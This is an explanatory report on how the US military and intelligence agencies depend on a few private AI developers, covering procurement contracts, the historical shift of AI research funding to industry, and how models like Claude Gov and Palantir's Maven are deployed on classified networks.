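# Government dependence on private AI developers for national security

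## Governments, defence contractors and AI developers

Armed forces and intelligence agencies rely on artificial intelligence that a few companies build, own and mostly run. These companies include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI division was formerly the separate company xAI. Civilians use their products to write software, summarise documents and answer questions. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes how the US military has adopted the same technology for recruiting, logistics, cybersecurity, intelligence and targeting.

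States have long bought arms from private firms, but AI is unusual because the state did not commission the technology, does not own it and has not built an equivalent. The companies that make it have aims of their own, with other customers, investors to satisfy and, in some cases, firm views about war. Most of the evidence on what happens when a state depends on such companies comes from the United States, where the leading Western developers are based and where one of them, Anthropic, had a public dispute with the military in 2026.

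### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Unlike older military software such as a missile's guidance program, which does one job, a single frontier model can translate an intercepted message, draft a supply order and look for flaws in a computer network.

The model is a neural network with layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Those strengths are numbers called weights. Engineers don't set them by hand. Instead, the developer runs examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, divides this training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict and compress text. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others,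 and the model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. The second stage matters politically because it is one of the places where a developer can teach the model to refuse requests. Some of the company's judgement about acceptable use therefore ends up in the weights, regardless of the contract's terms.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that pretraining a model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model, or inference, takes far less computing power per request, but a large organisation makes many requests. Customers usually send them over a network to computers that the developer or a cloud company operates, which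 gives the supplier considerable control. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, a conceptual paper with no experiments, Wei and Shu (2026) point out that a supplier can update the model, change what it refuses, raise the price or suspend access, and that it can do so without ill will.

Whoever has a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking anyone. They can also study it, retrain it for a special purpose or strip out its safeguards. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards. The strongest models are mostly closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights to itself. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

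A government that held a model's weights, however, could run the model for years without knowing why it gives a particular answer, because the weights are only numbers, with no explanation of how the model works. To make the next version, it would also need the training data, the training code and people who have trained such models before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers who publish weights generally withhold the code and data.

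### The organisations involved

The largest buyer discussed in this report is the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) brings AI into the armed forces. Intelligence agencies collect and analyse secret information. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, is part of the Pentagon, but the Central Intelligence Agency is not. The Department of Energy owns the national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, where government-funded scientists design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's largest supercomputers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a much smaller body, tests frontier models for the government.

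Governments' traditional defence suppliers are prime contractors, companies that hold a government contract directly and may bring in other firms as subcontractors. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) cites a Pentagon count in which the number of aerospace and defence primes fell from 51 in the 1990s to five: Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. None of the five is a leading developer of frontier models.

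Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle rent out computing power, including in data centres for classified work. Palantir, a data analytics company, sells the platforms through which soldiers and analysts often use AI models. Universities train many of the researchers that governments and companies want to hire, and publish research that both use.

The categories overlap. Google, for example, trains frontier models and also rents out cloud computing. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified systems. The companies, as listed in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) complaining about missing details, were developers (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Reflection), cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) and the chip designer Nvidia. A military user who asks an AI system a question may depend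 on three or four of these firms at once.

### How a government normally buys military technology

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explain that officials must establish that an acquisition is necessary and find the money before the Pentagon can make it. In *Defense Acquisitions*, a guide for Congress, Schwartz (2010) described three linked systems for setting requirements, allocating resources and acquiring. In the guide's 2014 edition, Schwartz (2014) counted design, engineering, construction, testing, deployment, upkeep and disposal as parts of acquisition.

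When the US Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft, it specifies the range, the payload and how hard the aircraft must be to detect. Congress approves the money. Companies compete with written proposals or prototypes, and the government pays the winner to develop the aircraft, deciding at set points whether to continue. By the time the aircraft enters service, officials have worked with its design for years because the government commissioned and funded it. The manufacturer also needs the government's permission to sell the aircraft abroad, so it has a strong interest in keeping the government, its main customer, satisfied.

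With a frontier model, this order is reversed. The developer decides what to train, funds it with commercial money and offers the result to banks, schools and software firms. The Pentagon becomes a customer after the design is finished. CDAO (2025) called this a "commercial-first approach" when it announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. The state gets a product within months, at a fraction of the development cost, that it might not be able to build at all. But its written requirement no longer shapes the core product, and it is subject to the developer's usage policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model, much as any other customer is. The state can bargain for better terms, but it cannot assume, as it could with the aircraft, that the product was built to do what it wants.

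Buying a commercial product does not guarantee speed either. The US Army tried to adapt a Microsoft augmented-reality headset for soldiers, under an agreement worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, describes hardware and software problems, delays, a smaller programme and a plan to hold a new competition. A headset that must survive rain and combat is harder to adapt than a text model on a server, so similar problems are possible with text models but should not be assumed.

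### Contracts and clearances

The Pentagon can buy AI under two main legal forms. One is the ordinary procurement contract, which follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook of thousands of pages. These contracts start from a requirement, usually require full and open competition, and include standard clauses on accounting, audits and termination that a commercial company will not have seen elsewhere. Bowne surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms and found that they regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite this process. The rules also let losing bidders challenge an award and let auditors see where the money went.

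An other transaction agreement is exempt from most of those rules. The two sides negotiate terms, including who owns the intellectual property, from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper." The government typically states a problem and the company proposes a solution. Congress first let the Pentagon use these agreements in 1989, for research projects at its Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. It later extended the authority to the whole department, to prototypes, and to production that follows a successful prototype. Pentagon spending commitments for prototypes and production through such agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. That is still far less than the value of ordinary contracts, which Bowne put at nearly $400 billion in 2020.

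In March 2025 the defence secretary made other transaction agreements the default for the Pentagon's software programmes. *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, notes that the orders urge officials to use these agreements for commercial products, although the statutes still require research or a prototype. But the definition of a prototype includes a novel application of commercial technology to defence, so a model that millions of people already use can qualify. The July 2025 awards were prototype agreements of this type, as The Decoder reported.

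The flexibility of prototype agreements has drawbacks. GAO examined 18 weapon programmes that had used them and found that ten planned to return to standard contracts for production, partly because officials wanted a better view of the contractor's costs. GAO also found that the Pentagon could not tell how many of its prototypes had led to production. If nearly every term is open to negotiation, so are the limits on what the military may do with an AI model, and a contract officer can end up settling what look like policy questions.

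Classified work also requires security clearances. After a background investigation, the government may clear a person to see classified information up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret. The person must also need the particular information for their job. A company needs its own clearance before it can do classified work, and the government must approve the computers it uses. As a result, a few cleared employees at an AI developer may know how the military uses the model but be barred from telling the colleagues who train it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers also lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold, even though spies have strong reasons to steal their models' weights.

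### Three kinds of dependence

People who worry about "dependence" on AI companies often mean different things by it, and it helps to separate them.

A government depends on a developer for knowledge when only the developer understands the system. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages of contract documents released through a lawsuit, reports that all four developers with July 2025 awards agreed to brief the Pentagon on their own models' performance and to forecast the risks of the next ones. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told the outlet that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the work. Her objection is reasonable, but assessors need access, and they have little. In introducing its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development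 inside frontier labs*, Anthropic concedes that outsiders cannot see what goes on inside AI companies. A bipartisan Senate bill would modestly expand oversight by adding reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

A government depends on a company for supply when only that company can provide what it needs. The United States has several developers to choose from, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets its president direct companies to prioritise national defence needs, though Bowne describes this power as rarely used. Most countries have neither advantage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. Nearly all other countries reach those models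 through foreign companies' interfaces and clouds, so a business decision in California or a legal order in Washington can cut off a ministry's access.

A government depends on an AI system for operations when the work would stop, or get much worse, without it. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in 2026, other developers were ready to sign contracts. Yet months later, according to Toh and Mullins, the Pentagon was still struggling to remove Anthropic's model, Claude, from mission-critical systems. The obstacle was the time, money and lost capability involved in replacing one supplier's model with another's. Wei and Shu propose testing for this kind of dependence by asking whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification.

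A government can end one kind of dependence on AI developers and still have the others. If it downloads an open-weight model, no company can cut off its access, but its officials understand no better how the model works. Contracts with five developers do little for a unit whose staff, software and working habits are all adapted to one of them. A government whose testers understand a model thoroughly might still have no other supplier for it.

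## How AI expertise came to sit in private companies

For most of the twentieth century, the US government paid for the research behind its most advanced weapons and often employed the scientists. It also funded much of the early work on artificial intelligence. AI expertise moved to companies over about sixty years, partly because the government changed what it funded and partly because, after 2012, only very rich companies could afford to advance the technology.

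### Wartime laboratories and Cold War grants

During the Second World War, the US government gathered scientists in laboratories to work on particular problems. They designed the atomic bomb at Los Alamos and developed radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The US Army paid engineers at the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables. Officials chose the problems, paid for the work and decided who could know about it.

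The Cold War greatly expanded this arrangement. In 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the federal government funded nearly two-thirds of American research and development (R&D), according to War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026). About 85 per cent of that money was for defence. Companies did much of the work. IBM built computers for the air-defence network. The missile and space programmes bought most of the first integrated circuits, which helped chip makers lower prices for other buyers.

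The US military also funded much of the early research on AI. The Navy paid for the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented in 1958. Today's frontier models are distant descendants of it. From the early 1960s, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, gave large and loosely supervised grants to AI researchers at MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon University. In 1969 Congress told the Pentagon to fund only research with a direct military purpose, and DARPA began asking for more specific results. Its Strategic Computing Initiative, launched in 1983, was meant to produce a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a planning aid for naval commanders. When progress fell short of the promises, DARPA cut its AI funding.

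Later DARPA projects produced useful technology, but consumer companies ended up with much of it. A Stanford team won the agency's 2005 race for driverless vehicles, and its leader, Sebastian Thrun, later started Google's self-driving car project. DARPA also paid the research institute SRI to develop a software assistant. SRI spun off a company called Siri, which Apple bought in 2010.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, contrasts AI with nuclear technology, which government laboratories led, and with the early internet, which came out of DARPA research. It says private companies have dominated AI since deep learning emerged. Private companies did build today's systems, but the paper leaves out DARPA's decades of support for AI research. The more important difference from the atomic bomb is where the researchers worked. The government never built an AI laboratory comparable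 to Los Alamos, and the AI researchers DARPA funded were mostly at universities, free to publish and to leave.

### Federal money moves away from companies

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a government statistics office, has research spending figures going back to 1953. Its *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) shows that federally funded R&D peaked at 1.86 per cent of the US economy in 1964. By 2024 it had fallen to 0.63 per cent, while business-funded R&D, which stayed below 1 per cent through the 1960s, had reached 2.54 per cent. Business overtook government as a funder in the 1980s, according to NSF's *New report shows that business R&D funding dominates the U.S. R&D enterprise*.

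These percentages can give the impression that Washington cut its research budget. In fact federal spending nearly doubled after inflation between 1964 and 2024, but the economy and business research grew much faster. The government also changed who did the research it paid for, as the NCSES series shows in billions of 2017 dollars:

| Who did the federally funded R&D | 1964 | 1987 | 2001 | 2024 |
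|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 44.6 | 54.1 | 22.7 | 28.3 |
| Universities | 6.1 | 14.6 | 25.5 | 45.6 |
| Federal laboratories and research centres | 26.2 | 38.4 | 43.6 | 63.7 |
| All, including others | 78.4 | 110.3 | 99.2 | 148.2 |

Federal R&D money for businesses peaked in 1987, near the end of President Reagan's arms build-up, and fell by 58 per cent over the next 14 years. In the same period, federal R&D money for universities rose by about three-quarters, and the government went on paying its own scientists.

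Most of the lost business money would have gone on aircraft, missiles and electronics, so the figures don't prove that Washington gave up a lead in AI. They do help explain why a software company founded around 2000 could grow very large without learning to work with the Pentagon. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) adds that the Pentagon supplied 80 per cent of federal R&D commitments to businesses in fiscal 2024. A company that doesn't want defence work therefore has few other federal sources of research money.

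### The merger of defence contractors

Military budgets fell when the Cold War ended. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, told the heads of the main defence companies over dinner at the Pentagon that the department could not keep all of them in business. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, called the evening the "Last Supper". The Pentagon encouraged mergers by letting companies charge some of their merger costs to their contracts. Martin Marietta merged with Lockheed in 1995, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. By 1998 the government thought consolidation had gone far enough, and it blocked Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman. The mergers left the five large prime contractors that Bowne lists.

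Having fewer companies reduced competition, but the separation of civilian and military work probably mattered more for AI. Several commercial technology companies sold their military divisions during these years. IBM sold its federal systems business in 1994, and Texas Instruments sold its defence electronics business to Raytheon in 1997. Before the sales, an engineer at one of these companies could move between civilian and military projects, and the same managers knew both sets of customers. Afterwards, most large defence contractors sold mainly to governments, although Boeing also sold airliners. Companies that were good at consumer computing had less reason to think about the Pentagon.

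### Deep learning and the cost of taking part

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, entered a neural network in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Each entry could make five guesses per image. Their network missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the next-best entry. The method became known as deep learning because the network has many layers.

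The winning network ran on two graphics chips made for video games, which a university could afford. But researchers soon found that the same method kept improving with a bigger network, more examples and more computing power. Large internet companies already had the examples, because their users uploaded photographs and typed search queries. They also had data centres for running their websites, and advertising revenue to pay for more. Google bought the Toronto group's start-up in 2013 and the London AI company DeepMind in 2014. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models.

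OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 to develop AI without ordinary investors. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars, mostly for computing, and that donations would not be enough. They created a profit-making arm and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.

Public-sector employers already had trouble matching the pay of AI researchers in 2016. OpenAI, then still purely a non-profit, paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million that year, when the general federal pay scale stopped at $160,300.

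*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 21 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America took industry jobs in 2004, and almost 70 per cent did in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. So companies had taken over almost all large-scale training before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

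### Why traditional contractors did not become developers

A defence contractor can do well for decades without taking the kind of risk that produced frontier models. Under a cost-plus contract, a common form for developing new weapons, the government repays the company's allowable costs and adds a fee. On research contracts with a fixed fee, the law limits that fee to 15 per cent of the estimated cost. If the Pentagon ordered a model estimated to cost $500 million on these terms, the contractor could earn a fee of at most $75 million. A contractor that trained the same model without an order would risk the whole $500 million. Commercial developers take that risk because a successful model may bring in hundreds of millions of users.

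Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined 1,743 federal AI contracts in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* and found that several kinds of cost-based contract were still in use. More agencies now pay a firm fixed price, which lets a supplier keep any money it saves. But a fixed price works only if both sides can specify beforehand what the supplier will deliver.

Military acquisition starts from a written requirement, but it is often impossible to specify in advance what a frontier model will do. Developers regularly train a larger model without knowing exactly what it will be able to do. An officer in 2018 would probably not have written a requirement for a chatbot that could also write software and summarise intelligence reports, and a contractor who proposed one would have struggled to find a budget to charge it to.

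The lack of a mass market was probably the largest obstacle. A developer with 100 million paying customers can recover the cost of a $500 million training run by charging each of them $5, but a contractor with a single customer has to charge that customer the full amount. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, estimates that US agencies spent about $810 million on AI contracts and other transaction agreements in 2024, across all suppliers and uses. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so that might have paid for a few of them, with nothing left to run them.

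Contractors were also at a disadvantage in hiring. A 2013 law limited how much of one employee's pay a company could charge to government contracts, initially to $487,000 a year, although agencies may make exceptions for scientists and engineers. Companies could pay more out of their profits, but those were already low by Silicon Valley standards. Citizenship requirements further limited whom contractors could hire. In 2024, people on temporary visas earned 61 per cent of US doctorates in computer and information sciences, the National Science Board reports. Commercial developers can hire them if they can arrange the visas, but contractors usually need US citizens for classified work because the government rarely gives foreigners access to secrets.

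This argument rests on incentives, and there's no clean way to measure how much each obstacle mattered. Contractors did have some AI talent. Raytheon, for instance, bought BBN in 2009, which had a long record of DARPA-funded work on speech recognition. Having commercial customers didn't guarantee success either. IBM had plenty of them and a famous AI research group, but it isn't among the leading frontier developers. SpaceX is the closest thing to an exception, since it launches military satellites and also trains frontier models. But it acquired the ability to train them by absorbing xAI, which had raised its money from private investors.

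### The concentration in figures

The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of notable AI models, chosen for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for how often other researchers cite them. Stanford HAI used the list to count 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, companies and universities jointly produced five, and universities alone produced one. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. None of the twenty organisations that Stanford HAI charts for the year is a traditional defence contractor. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, and its list would not include a secret government model. However, a secret project on the scale of OpenAI's would need an enormous number of chips, which are hard to hide.

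Chip ownership is concentrated as well. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Egan and colleagues put the private share of AI computing power in the United States at almost 94 per cent.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that the Pentagon has relied on, depend on suppliers themselves. They own very little of the computing hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers were using in December 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The middle estimates were 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceX's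 AI division. The ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI's capacity had grown about 17-fold in two years.

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* compares about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024 with $285.9 billion in US private investment in 2025 alone. The two figures measure different things. Private investment is money that investors put into AI companies, which may spend it on salaries, advertising or data centres. The public figure leaves out AI work by the government's own employees, and the procurement database behind it does not list classified contracts.

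A fairer comparison looks only at research spending in a single year. US businesses spent $65 billion on AI research and development in 2023, according to the National Science Board. Federal AI grants and contracts came to about $4.9 billion that year, calculated by subtracting one year's running total from the next in Stanford HAI's series. On that basis, businesses spent around 13 times as much.

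Denford and colleagues report much larger federal numbers. For contracts dated from September 2023 to March 2026, they count $7.2 billion committed and $91.8 billion in potential value, with the Pentagon responsible for 98.9 per cent of the potential value. They include any contract whose description mentions AI, however small a part AI plays in the work. They sometimes call the potential value spending, which is misleading because it is a ceiling that the government may never reach. Even the full $91.8 billion, spread over several years, is less than a third of the private investment in 2025.

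New graduates show the same imbalance, though it has eased a little. Of the AI PhDs who graduated in the United States and Canada in 2024 and whose jobs fit one of three categories, 288 went to industry, 145 to academia and nine to government, according to survey data published by Stanford HAI. Only two went to government in 2021. Industry's share has fallen from a peak of 77 per cent in 2022 to 65 per cent, and most of the growth since then has gone to universities. Stanford HAI says this challenges the idea of an academic "brain drain". That's fair for new graduates, but the survey doesn't count established professors who leave for companies. Its "industry" category includes banks, carmakers and defence contractors as well as AI developers.

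### Did companies displace the government?

The US government had no frontier AI laboratory for companies to displace. It funded university research, and still does. According to the National Science Board, federal agencies funded 40 per cent of US basic research in 2024, more than any other source. AAU, an association of research universities, puts the federal share of all R&D at universities at 52 per cent. The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026) finds that the federal government also funds a quarter of doctoral students and nearly half of postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering. Many of the people AI developers hire trained at public expense.

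In 2018, when most AI funding in the United States was already private, Will Carter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned that companies would neglect long-term research. Carter said in Axios' *A power shift in AI funding may hobble the U.S.* that private investors wanted results in about three years, which was too short for meaningful advances in AI. Carter was wrong about the next eight years, when private developers made most of the large advances. But they built on ideas that had needed long-term funding. Canadian public money, for example, supported Hinton's research through years when few companies cared about neural networks.

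That patient funding has become less central. The federal share of basic research funding was 58 per cent in 2000, and business has since raised its share from 19 to 34 per cent. The Pentagon's part in open AI research also looks small. According to Stanford HAI, it accounted for 74 per cent of federal spending on AI contracts and other transaction agreements in 2024 but only 2 per cent of spending on AI grants. The National Science Foundation and the health department, which includes the National Institutes of Health, supplied nearly 80 per cent of the grants. Some defence research money reaches universities through contracts, so 2 per cent understates the Pentagon's contribution, but the Pentagon now acts much more as a buyer of AI than as a funder of AI research.

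Less of the knowledge now becomes public. DARPA's university researchers generally published their methods. Stanford HAI found that in 2025 developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, and only four with code that anyone could freely use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models, or how long they trained them. A government scientist who reads every published paper will therefore still lack much of what a developer's engineers know. Congress also increasingly hears about AI from companies. Industry supplied 13 per cent of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017 and 37 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, while academics' share fell to 15 per cent.

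The government has plenty of its own technical ability. NCSES reports that scientists and engineers in federally run facilities carried out $52.9 billion of R&D in fiscal 2025, and the Pentagon accounted for 77 per cent of it. They know a great deal about radar, explosives, aircraft and codes. The state mainly lacks experience in training frontier models, which people get by doing it repeatedly on very expensive computers.

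Defence companies have adapted to the same shortage. Denford and colleagues found that small firms, many of them near military bases, dominated federal AI contracting in 2022, and that larger ones such as Booz Allen Hamilton, Accenture Federal Services and Palantir had entered the market by 2024. Palantir had early backing from the CIA's investment fund, In-Q-Tel. Anduril, founded in 2017, makes drones, sensors and the software that connects them. It develops many of its products with investors' money before the Pentagon orders them, which avoids some of the limits of cost-plus work. Both companies know how to connect a model to military data and equipment, but neither trains frontier models, and both have turned to AI developers for them.

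## How a commercial model becomes part of a government system

The first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks was Anthropic's Claude, offered through a partnership that Palantir announced in November 2024. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks. A cloud company, a prime contractor and several sets of security officials stood between Anthropic and the analysts who used it.

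### From the developer to the analyst

Training comes first and costs the most, but little of it is specific to government. Anthropic then makes separate versions, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. An ordinary chatbot may refuse to work with classified documents, which makes it useless to someone who handles them all day. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), these versions refuse classified material less often, handle defence and intelligence documents better, and know more of the languages and dialects that intelligence agencies need. The announcement gives no test scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvements are.

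The safeguards around the model change too. The fullest public description is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit over its exclusion from Pentagon work. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic runs software that looks for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. The court ruled mostly for Anthropic in August 2026, but the government won in another court a month later, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

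That leaves the model's training and the usage policy. The policy for military customers was looser than the commercial one and allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It is a contractual promise that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

Before a commercial model reaches a classified network, the government has to approve both the company and the computer system. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance. The Pentagon classifies systems by Impact Level. In June 2025, officials approved Claude for Levels 4 and 5, the highest for unclassified work. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026).

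An official must also sign an authority to operate, accepting the risk of running a particular system on a particular network. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in September 2026 that getting from a first public notice to this signature could take 18 months. Choosing a supplier could now take less than ten days, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), so faster contracting removes only a small part of the wait.

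Anthropic stops taking part in running Claude Gov once it hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through partners' platforms since March 2025. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each version before approving it for operational use.

A model can use secret files without being trained on them. Typically, software finds the documents or sensor records relevant to a user's question and sends them to the model with the question, leaving the model's weights unchanged. At the Pentagon, much of that software belongs to Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, draws on unpublished Palantir documents that describe tools for analysing uploaded files and for building assistants that use an organisation's information. A third tool lets staff build and test automated functions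 without writing code. Whatever they build this way depends on Palantir's software as well as the model.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said in March 2026 that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and that it had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon (Scientific American, *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Claude could still affect who was attacked. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, says the Pentagon used Claude to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the February 2026 strikes on Iran.

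### What the Pentagon has bought

The Pentagon's main purchases overlap, and the same companies appear in several of them.

| Purchase | Companies | What it provides | Published scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype awards, July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Help with building AI agents for military tasks | Up to $200 million each |
| GenAI.mil, opened December 2025 | Google, later also OpenAI and xAI | AI tools for unclassified work | 1.3 million users in five months |
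| Maven Smart System | Palantir, with other companies' models inside | Intelligence, planning and targeting on a shared map | More than 20,000 users in May 2025 |
| Classified network agreements, May 2026 | SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | AI on secret and more highly classified networks | No value announced |

The $200 million figures are ceilings, so the Pentagon may have spent much less. When the awards were made, CDAO noted that staff could already use several of these models through the Army's Ask Sage workspace, the Advana data platform and Maven. The new agreements brought in the developers directly to help redesign whole tasks around their models.

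GenAI.mil has far more users than the other systems, but its usage figures are weak evidence of how useful it is. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reports that its 1.3 million users entered "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. Even 90 million would be only about 70 prompts per user, or three a week. The announcement also reports hundreds of thousands of agents, AI tools that carry out tasks in several steps. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil or use it inside their email. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. Another official liked the platform so much that they refused to look at any work that staff had not run through AI at least once.

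The Maven Smart System is older and closer to combat. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to sort through drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018, and Palantir became the main contractor. The system now puts many kinds of intelligence on one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Specialised image-recognition models draw boxes around possible targets. A user can select a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, time and fuel, and order a strike from the same screen.

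Language models such as Claude came later. They let users question the system in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS credited them with making targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

The evidence for Maven's speed is fairly strong. The military used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq invasion. But neither figure shows how many of the targets were correct. Toh and Ayoub argue that many claims about the technology's effectiveness remain untested, and that officers may approve its suggestions too readily.

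The Pentagon is committing to Maven for the long term. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered it to become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command, such as those for the Pacific and the Middle East, already used it. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for coordinating fire. By September, Stanley said, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and the department was adding supply and budget data to it.

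The Pentagon promised in its May announcement to prevent "AI vendor lock", and it has made progress with models. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the department was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. But most of the military reaches intelligence and targeting tools through Palantir's Maven platform, and each function that moves onto it makes Palantir harder to replace.

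### Who can change a model after delivery

Wei and Shu warned that a supplier can alter a model or cut off access to it, which is true when the model runs on the supplier's own computers. Anthropic could not do either on the Pentagon's classified networks.

When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, a formal finding that a supplier endangers sensitive government systems, it relied on a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. In court the government backed away from this. The district court treated the following facts as undisputed:

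- The weights of a deployed model are static, so it does not degrade or change by itself.
- Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model, and it cannot see the prompts that military users type.
- Anthropic cannot patch Claude as a software company patches a program. It has to train a new model, which then replaces the old one completely.
- Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the replacement before it enters service.

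These facts come from Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, and no independent inspection has been made public. They are still plausible, because a classified network is cut off from the developer's systems. But they apply only to the developer. Whoever runs the servers, which for Claude Gov meant the Pentagon and its contractors, can normally switch a model off, replace it or rewrite the standing instructions that go with every prompt.

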